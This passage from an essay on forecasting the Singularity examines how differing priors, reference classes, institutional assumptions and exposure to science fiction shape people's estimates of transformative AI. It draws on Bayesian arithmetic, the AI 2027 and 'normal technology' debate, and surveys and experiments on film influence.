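If unfamiliarity causes doubt, people who know more about AI or use it more should find the predictions more probable. One survey did find that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. As with science fiction, though, people may become familiar with the subject because they already believe the predictions. Researchers could test this better by teaching a randomly chosen group about AI, teaching another group about something else, and comparing how probable the two groups then find the predictions. They could test exponential growth bias the same way, by checking whether a short lesson like the one Lammers and colleagues gave makes people expect transformative technology sooner.

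If sceptics doubt out of habit, events should also surprise them more often than believers, and developments to which they gave a 5 per cent chance should happen much more than 5 per cent of the time. A fair count must include developments that did not happen. Someone who gave a 90 per cent chance to a Singularity by 2021 made as large an error as someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2026. The count must also use forecasts written down beforehand, because people can easily believe afterwards that they saw an event coming.

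## The view that people start from different reasonable assumptions

Two people can both reason well and still disagree about the Singularity because they started with different priors. The same news can then move their views further apart for a while.

### Two readers of the same news

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a credence in a claim given new evidence, and it is simplest when written with odds. A 30 per cent chance is odds of 30 to 70. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

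Suppose that some news about AI had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the Singularity is coming this century, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the news multiplies each person's odds by 5. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent moves from odds of 1:99 to 5:99, or about 4.8 per cent. An enthusiast who starts at 30 per cent moves from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68 per cent.

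Both followed the rule exactly. The sceptic still thinks the Singularity very unlikely, the enthusiast now expects it, and the gap between them has more than doubled. Here is what happens if more news of the same strength arrives, each piece independent of the others:

| Pieces of news | Sceptic | Enthusiast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 68% | 63 |
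| 2 | 20% | 91% | 71 |
| 3 | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |

So a widening disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is biased. But the calculation only assumes the starting points, and anyone defending the view still has to explain why one sensible person might start at 1 per cent and another at 30.

### Which past events to compare it with

One common way to get a prior is to pick a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar, and see how those turned out. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes three that people have used for the Singularity:

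| Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world, good or evil | They have always failed, so this one will too |
| The beginnings of farming and industry | A new and much faster kind of economic growth could start |
| The origin of life, and human design taking over from evolution | The change could exceed anything in economic history |

The economist Robin Hanson favours the comparison with farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. The industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. By these figures, another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, although the article gives a week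 to a month. Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, said only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He accepts that past cases predict better than detailed plans when there are many of them and they closely resemble the new one. For example, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day early, as they had with earlier essays. But there have been no earlier Singularities to use for comparison. In a message to Hanson, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) added that people tend to choose an analogy after they have decided what the answer should be. If he is right, people often use a reference class to justify a prior they already hold. Hanson replied that he had offered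 many arguments besides the growth record, and that Yudkowsky should examine how well other people had done when they reasoned with abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

The choice of starting assumption can change a forecast greatly even when everyone uses the same formula. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the simplest version of his model, if the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *X*, then after *n* failed years the chance in the next year is 1 in (*X* + *n*). A traditional rule for cases of complete ignorance sets *X* at 2. After 64 failed years, this gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the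 following year and about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought that an even chance in the first year was absurd. He based his estimate on classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and preferred an *X* between 100 and 1,000, which gives a chance by 2036 of 9 and 1 per cent respectively. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years raised the estimates, because both were growing fast. His central figure was 8 per cent, with anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible, and he expected other people to reach different answers.

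These figures deliberately leave out what AI systems could do in 2021, let alone what they can do now, so they aren't sensible credences for today. Still, in Davidson's model, six decades without success are not enough to bring the chance much below 5 per cent. A chance that low requires having thought, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Base rates, mechanisms and institutions

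Some people distrust any long argument about how the future will unfold, because so many such arguments have failed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks in *The Singularity Is Far* whether anyone writing before 1950 made a forecast about the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He also thinks the lack of a good counterargument to a forecast matters less the further ahead the forecast reaches. Yudkowsky would rather reason from causes, but he expects this to yield only weak and vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Both could agree that nobody can predict the year in which that would happen.

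Reasoning from causes doesn't guarantee agreement either. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, built a model based on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge a serious weakness in the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: people disagree strongly about to what extent that length will grow faster than exponentially as computing power increases, and their answers can lead to vastly different predicted dates.

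People also start from different assumptions about how quickly institutions adopt new technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but gradual. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method (such as language models), products that use it (such as AI code editors), early adoption, and the slower adaptation of whole organisations. Neither the invention nor the product changes how a hospital works until the hospital reorganises itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

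Someone who thinks AI will spread only as fast as hospitals and governments adopt it can believe every report about a new model's abilities and still expect 2035 to look fairly familiar. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly.

### Nielsen's range for a reasonable person

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out how far apart two reasonable people could be. He had heard intelligent people say with complete certainty that the Singularity was nonsense, and others say with similar certainty that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's prediction into three events:

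- **A:** Within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** The world changes so much as a result that it becomes unrecognisable.

B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen asked which probabilities a person could assign without claiming to know more about brains and computers than anyone did, rather than arguing for particular ones. Someone who gave A only a 1 per cent chance would need a deep insight into why human thought is beyond computers, and Nielsen thought nobody had one. Someone who gave it 99 per cent would have to rule out unknown obstacles and the collapse of civilisation. He had in mind a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were certain they could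 spell a word got it right only about 80 per cent of the time.

| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Lowest product | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2% |
| Highest product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% |

He rounded the moderate range to between 1 and 50 per cent, which covers both readers in the earlier example. He was most struck by the bottom of the wider range, 1 in 500, which a person would reach by taking the most pessimistic defensible view of every step. He thought even that was close to a serious possibility. He concluded that people mock the idea mainly because it sounds like science fiction, and that anyone who dismisses it should give a careful argument.

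The essay exposes overconfidence well, but its lower limit depends on how many steps one counts. Splitting B into two steps, each with a minimum of 0.1, would cut the lowest result from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent. A single chain of steps can also make an outcome look too improbable if there are other ways to reach it. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes with many possible routes, and that an intelligence explosion is one of them. If three independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent.

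Progress since 2011 is relevant mostly to A. If everyone now gave A a 95 per cent chance and kept Nielsen's widest limits for the other probabilities, the range of overall estimates would still run from about 2 to 77 per cent. Two people who agree about A can therefore still disagree widely about what would follow it.

### Do the two sides name the same evidence and converge?

If this explanation is right, people should be able to state their assumptions, agree on what evidence would settle their differences, and disagree less as that evidence arrives. They state their assumptions reasonably well, and Davidson even gave his readers a tool for entering their own.

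The two sides have found it harder to agree on what evidence would be decisive. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats AI that improves itself as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Their original essay barely mentioned self-improvement, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where a better design can't remove them. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their position. In Bayesian terms, they give news about AI's abilities a likelihood ratio close to 1. Their position is consistent, but it means that the announcements that excite their opponents do almost nothing to settle the argument.

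*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) was written by people from both sides after a search for strong near-term disagreements had failed. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. The paper also records a shared expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI has already done so, but this doesn't show which side was right, because it surprised both about equally.

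By November 2026, the research group METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, and estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. They now all expected that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

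Others read the situation differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but should have made much of that change months earlier. The novelist Ramez Naam, already a critic of such forecasts, used figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and concluded in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the forecasts and real work was growing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, had found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

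This isn't convergence, but it doesn't show that anyone is biased either, because the two companies may really differ. Outsiders also couldn't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR's judgement might give the report a likelihood ratio of 5, while one who thinks such a report would probably have appeared anyway might give it 1.2, which would raise a credence of 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent.

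A defender of this view can excuse almost any failure to converge. Whenever two people read the same report and still disagree, the defender can say that they had different assumptions about its source. This excuse would be harder to make if both sides wrote down in advance their forecasts of something they could both measure, and how much each result would change their views.

### Where the priors come from

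A coherent prior can still have a bad origin. Suppose the sceptic and the enthusiast know the same facts and differ only in temperament, one being cautious and the other excitable. The enthusiast's starting odds are about 42 times the sceptic's. Neither has any evidence to justify this difference, which is larger than two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, could produce.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that people with different priors have no grounds for favouring their own. To do so, they would need some reason to think that the process that gave them their prior was more reliable than the processes that gave other people theirs. He calls the underlying condition "pre-rationality". *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains it as a requirement that people treat how they came to their beliefs like a piece of evidence. A cautious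 temperament is not evidence about how hard it is to build a superintelligence, so people who learn that their prior came from such a temperament should give that prior less weight.

Hanson asks only for a reason to prefer one's own starting point to someone else's. People can meet this demand even though every belief has causes, nobody can justify all their beliefs from scratch, and a person who gave up every prior with a doubtful history might have none left. Davidson, for example, can point to the historical cases behind his numbers. "It just seems far-fetched" and "it feels inevitable" are both weak reasons.

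Culture raises the same problem on a larger scale. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the AI industry of exploiting a long history of stories about intelligent machines, so that the public is ready to believe its warnings. If such stories raised someone's prior from 1 to 30 per cent, that person could apply Bayes' rule correctly to all later evidence and still hold the belief mostly because of fiction. A sceptic's prior of 1 per cent is just as much a product of habit if it comes from never having seen the world change quickly.

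## Whether science fiction changes what people expect

If science fiction shapes what people expect, those who watch more of it should think the technologies it depicts are more likely. Surveys can show whether they do, but establishing that the films are the reason is much harder.

### Watching, immersion and belief

In February 2024, two researchers had the survey firm Qualtrics question 1,015 American adults about mind uploading and terraforming (altering another planet so that people can live there). Respondents rated their support for developing each technology from 0 to 4, and the likelihood that people would develop it from 0 ("very unlikely") to 3 ("very likely").

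Respondents' support for a technology did not closely match how likely they thought it was. They rated uploading and terraforming about equally likely, at 1.76 and 1.72, a little above the middle of the scale. Yet on the support scale, where 2 is the midpoint, they on balance opposed developing uploading (1.72) and favoured developing terraforming (2.28). Men supported both technologies more than other respondents did, but were no more likely to expect them.

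The survey also asked how often people watched science-fiction films or series. Those who watched at least a few times a month rated how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. Researchers call this immersion, or absorption in a story, *narrative transportation*. The survey also asked how closely people followed news about science and technology. All three measures ran from 0 to 3.

On its own, each of the three was associated with more support and higher expected likelihood, while total time spent on television and films was not. Because the same people may score high on all three, the researchers estimated the link for each with the others held constant, along with age, education, income, religion, politics and other background factors. The table shows the difference in people's answers for each one-point increase in a habit. A dash means the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

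| | Support for uploading | Uploading is likely | Support for terraforming | Terraforming is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction, directly | 0.27 | – | – | – |
| Immersion | – | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Watching, by way of immersion | – | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Watching, in total | 0.31 | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Following science news | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Watching science fiction did not directly predict finding either technology likely. Immersion did, and following science news did so more strongly.

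The third row is an example of *mediation*, in which one thing is linked to another through a third. If frequent viewers are more immersed, and immersed people think terraforming more likely, then viewing has an indirect link with belief even if it has no direct one. The published figures imply that each step up in viewing went with about 0.7 more immersion, and each point of immersion went with 0.16 more expected likelihood. The indirect link is the product of these two numbers, about 0.11. The total link was only 0.08, so the direct one must have been about −0.03, close to zero. Among equally immersed people, then, those who watched more often were no more inclined to expect terraforming.

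A weakness of the immersion score is that anyone who watched less than a few times a month automatically got 0, so it partly measures whether a person watches at all. The link is also small. Moving from no immersion to the maximum was associated with a rise of 0.27 in how likely uploading seemed, about a quarter of the distance from one answer to the next, compared with a rise of 0.87 for moving from ignoring science news to following it very closely.

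That comparison slightly exaggerates the advantage of news, because people differed more in immersion than in how closely they followed the news. News is still the better predictor. A typical difference between respondents (one standard deviation) in following the news was associated with a rise of 0.24 for both uploading and terraforming, compared with 0.10 and 0.18 for immersion. News is also a better reason for a belief, since a report may quote someone who works on the technology. In 2022, for instance, American newspapers and television reported claims by NASA scientists that people could terraform Mars.

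None of these figures shows what causes what. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether the viewing or the belief came first. The researchers thought it implausible that many people hold views about uploading or terraforming strong enough to affect what they watch. That is fair, but a broader interest in technology could affect both their viewing and their beliefs. Someone who has loved machines since childhood may, for that reason, watch science fiction, become absorbed in it, follow technology news and expect uploading. This would be a *selection effect*, a difference between groups caused by who joins them rather than by membership itself.

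Mediation analysis doesn't solve this problem, because the calculation works just as well with the causal order reversed. A person who already thinks terraforming is feasible may find it easier to become absorbed in a drama about settlers on Mars.

### How students in Budapest used films

Interviews reveal more about how people use fiction when they think about the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected.

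Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the standard plots from internet jokes and from friends. Surveys that measure exposure by counting hours of viewing would miss people who know the plots without watching the films.

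However, mentioning a film doesn't show that someone thinks the future it depicts is any more probable. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand. When asked for a terrible future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!", which saved a long description.

People's own reports of influence aren't much better as evidence. In Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. But the researchers recruited first on forums about science fiction and AI, then through their own contacts, and about a third of the respondents had doctorates. The example of the seven students in Budapest also suggests that people don't always notice what they draw on.

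The students found disaster easier to picture than success. Their bad futures had plots, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who were no longer needed, while their good futures were mostly short lists of conveniences, such as robots that cook and wash the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one explained that there were far more depictions of it because it offered more drama. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

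Most students thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They generally gave the vivid disasters a low probability and placed them 100 to 200 years away, but they thought the duller future of helpful household robots was achievable. Being able to picture an uprising was therefore not enough to make the students expect one.

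People who move film plots a century or two into the future resemble the Swedish respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence but placed it more than twenty years away. A distant date lets people accept that something is possible without having to do anything about it. Vicsek and Pinter worry about this because distant threats tend to motivate people less than near ones.

A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so one-sidedly negative that they became more favourable to AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. Eden described this kind of doubt, but the interviews did not test how common it is.

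Films were less important in the later interviews. Before ChatGPT, few students had used anything they regarded as real AI, and films were often their main source of ideas about it. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought that fluent chatbots made the films look less far-fetched, while others thought that using the chatbots showed how exaggerated the films were.

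The two groups contained different people, and much else had changed in the three years between them, so the comparison can't isolate ChatGPT's effect. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public either. Still, the change makes sense, because people who talk to a chatbot every day have less need to learn about AI from films. Older studies may therefore overstate how much science fiction influences people today, at least in their beliefs about AI. Fiction may still matter more for beliefs about mind uploading, which nobody has experienced.

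### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

Psychologists have tested whether merely imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reports that students who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than did those who had imagined a Ford victory.

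In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the championship the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predicted win-loss records did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain how the imagined event might come about. This made no further difference, so the change in estimates seems to have come from imagining the event rather than explaining it.

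Carroll's explanation was the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If this is right, an event that people struggle to imagine should seem less likely after they have tried. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) found that the effect of imagining an illness did depend on how easy it was to picture.

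The same thing happens when people judge themselves. In a 1991 experiment, people asked to recall six occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people asked to recall twelve. The second group had twice as many examples but found them harder to recall, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

This mechanism could contribute to both belief and disbelief in the Singularity. Most people would struggle to picture life as an uploaded mind, but it becomes easier after watching "San Junipero", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which two lovers are reunited after death in a simulated world. A film cannot give viewers as clear a picture of a mind far more intelligent than its scriptwriters. Someone who tries and fails to imagine what such a mind would do may conclude that it could never exist, although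 the failure reflects the limits of human imagination more than the limits of machines.

Carroll's students were judging familiar events only weeks or months away, and many of them probably had no firm opinion to begin with. Forecasting 2045 is a very different task. The interviews in Budapest suggest another limit, since the students there discounted the future they could picture most easily. They may have known that it was easy to picture because screenwriters like it, which would be a good reason to ignore how easy it was. One of them estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control.

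### Details add credibility and subtract probability

A film about machines taking over shows which machines do it, how, and who resists. Every detail makes the story less probable, because the whole story can't be more probable than any part of it. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *conjunction rule*, and in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) they showed that people readily break it.

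In an April 1982 study, 245 students estimated the probabilities of various events in 1983. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for any such flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by a California earthquake, although the first category includes the second.

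Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

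One objection is that nobody in these two studies saw both versions, so the second group of forecasters may have learned from the question that an invasion of Poland could lead to a break in relations. If so, the second group reasoned well enough, and the first group had failed to think of that possibility. Fiction could be useful in the same way, by pointing out a route to disaster that people had overlooked.

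That probably explains part of the effect, but not all of it, because people also make the mistake when both versions are in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man, Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey. They asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58 per cent chose the second. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the share fell to 29 per cent. So the error was twice as common when one detail seemed to explain the other, as events in a well-made plot usually do.

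Here is how the arithmetic works for a film like *The Terminator*, with made-up probabilities:

- People lose control of a powerful AI at some point this century: 20 per cent.
- If they do, it is a military system: 30 per cent.
- If it is, it starts a nuclear war: 10 per cent.
- If it does, the survivors fight humanlike robots: 5 per cent.

The probability of the whole plot is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent. Loss of control alone, the first item on the list, is more than 600 times as probable. A viewer who finds the plot convincing and gives it a probability of 5 per cent therefore puts it far too high. But a viewer who sensibly dismisses the plot and also dismisses loss of control makes a larger error in percentage points, because they treat a 20 per cent probability as nearly 0.

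Factual forecasts can mislead in the same way. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, asks readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Kurzweil's forecasts contain many dates and descriptions, and *AI 2027* is itself a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using a scenario as the main way of estimating a probability. A single storyline also draws attention away from outcomes that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely, which is the error Muehlhauser had in mind.

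### Treating a story as a precedent

Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he accepts that hardly anyone believes these stories. People who saw the *Terminator* films did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. But he argues that they still treat the story as though it were a historical case. They ask whether a very intelligent AI would start a nuclear war, as it did in the films, much as they might ask whether a policy that failed in one country would fail in another.

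Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone argued that Vinge did not expect links between brains and computers to raise intelligence very much, and cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a link but didn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that Vinge had invented both the character and the hardware to suit his plot.

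He argues in part that storytellers have different aims from forecasters. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observes that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat the robots, but it would be less fun to watch. A novelist also has to choose one version of events, and can't write that the hero carried a sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20.

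Yudkowsky's more original point is about where a discussion starts. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possibilities. He calls the future in *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it is as specific as one choice among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures. Narrowing these to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and choosing one of the four would take only two more. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find the few futures that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step and taken the candidate from a film.

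The 100 is only an illustration, and the essay has no data on how films affect people's beliefs. But it suggests that a resemblance to fiction should carry almost no weight. Studios would make films about murderous robots whether or not real machines were going to be dangerous, because such films sell. The existence of the films therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should not make anyone more or less confident that AI will be dangerous.

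People repeat exciting claims more than dull ones, so a thrilling forecast's fame is only weak evidence that experts find it convincing. Its drama does not make the arguments for it any better or worse.

### What happens when researchers show people films

Scholars often assume that stories about AI shape public opinion. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics, who thought the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. These are informed opinions, but the study did not measure the stories' influence. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, wrote that researchers still knew relatively little about whether or how such stories affect public opinion.

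The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested one version of the claim in 2018 and described the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen from a list, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the respondents were asked about the films first, so that they would have fictional robots in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. Carpenter and Young also tested whether the term "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

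Neither the order of the questions nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, the label also hadn't changed support for a ban. But people who had seen many of the films opposed the weapons more, and the most avid viewers opposed them even more when the questions about films came first.

The finding about avid viewers is only suggestive. They chose how much to watch, so their greater opposition may be another selection effect. The researchers did control the order of the questions, which makes the extra opposition better evidence of influence, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common. The study also measured whether people opposed the weapons, not whether they expected anyone to build them. It shows that a brief reminder of films does little to most people's attitudes, but it can't establish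 the effect of watching them for years.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comparable film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what care robots might do, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points.

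However, they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later. Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect instead. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point, each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more of a feeling that care robots fitted the student's own outlook, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 more willingness. Multiplying the three gives an indirect effect of about 0.30. But only the film's effect on clarity comes from random assignment. Students who already liked the idea of care robots may simply have said that they understood it better.

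The experiment also did not measure how likely people thought the technology was, and it could hardly have done so, because the questionnaire told both groups that service robots would be in wide use within a few years. It does show that one film can give people a clear and lasting concept of a technology they have rarely encountered. If Carroll and Sherman were right that things seem more likely when they are easier to imagine, a clearer concept should make the technology seem more likely, but that remains an inference from separate experiments.

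Other experiments suggest that people resist fiction less than they think. Appel and colleagues describe studies in which people used claims from a story, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. They did this less when the story was set in a fantastic world than in an ordinary one, so science fiction might influence people less than realistic fiction does. Three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Fiction can evidently change some attitudes without changing closely related ones, so evidence that it changes approval or fear doesn't show that it changes what people expect.

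### How to separate influence from self-selection

A good experiment would assign films at random and ask viewers how likely it is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that people will upload a human mind by some fixed date. It would need far more people than Appel and colleagues had. Suppose that answers typically vary by about 30 percentage points from person to person. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is to divide that variation by the difference one hopes to detect, square the result and multiply by 16. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 16 × (30 ÷ 5)², or 576 people in each group. With 28 in each, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

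Participants who are questioned right after the film may guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers could ask again some weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, and include questions about technologies that the film didn't show. If credence rose for uploading but not for fusion power, that would suggest that the film had a specific effect and hadn't just made people expect more of technology in general.

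The researchers could measure self-selection in the same study by letting half the participants choose their film. Everyone would state their credence a few weeks in advance. Suppose those who then choose the film about uploading started at 25 per cent, and those who choose the other film started at 15. That 10-point gap is self-selection, because it existed before anyone saw a film. If, among the participants without a choice, those assigned to the uploading film end at 21 per cent and the rest at 19, the film's influence is 2 points. An ordinary survey would show a gap of about 12 points between the two kinds of viewer, and researchers might attribute all of it to the film.

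One evening at the cinema is little exposure compared with a lifetime of viewing. Researchers could test longer exposure by giving a random half of a large group a free subscription to a science-fiction channel for a year. Not everyone would use it. If the subscription turned an extra quarter of the recipients into regular viewers, and the average credence of all recipients ended up 1 point higher than that of the other half, the effect on those new viewers would be about 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4 points.

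Robot uprisings would be a poor subject for any of these experiments, because even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know the plot, so the comparison group would already have been exposed to the idea. Mind uploading would be a better subject. Researchers could also use two films, one in which uploading makes people happy and one in which it traps them. If both films made viewers think uploading was more likely to happen, but only the happy one made them approve of it, the likely cause would be how vividly the films depict uploading. If only the happy film made uploading seem more likely, that would suggest viewers believed in it because they hoped for it.

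## Whether hopes, fears and personality change estimates of likelihood

According to the strict form of the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a life-saving technology will arrive at the very end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using 95 dates for human-level AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from predictions made since 1950.

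Many predictors had given a range of years or a phrase such as "within thirty years", so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die, and they measured the gap between the expected year of death and the year predicted for AI. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, had a gap of five years or less in either direction.

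Chance alone could produce almost as many, since about nine of the 55 gaps would fall within that ten-year window if they were spread evenly over sixty years. The habit of predicting about twenty years ahead could add a few more. About a third of the experts' dates lay 16 to 25 years ahead, so a predictor with twenty years left to live could fit the law just by giving a common answer.

The strict law therefore looks false for human-level AI, but a looser version is harder to rule out. A 30-year-old who expects AI in twenty years counts against the strict law but may still be hoping to benefit from it. Armstrong also made all the judgement calls himself, and the collection includes only people who announced a date.

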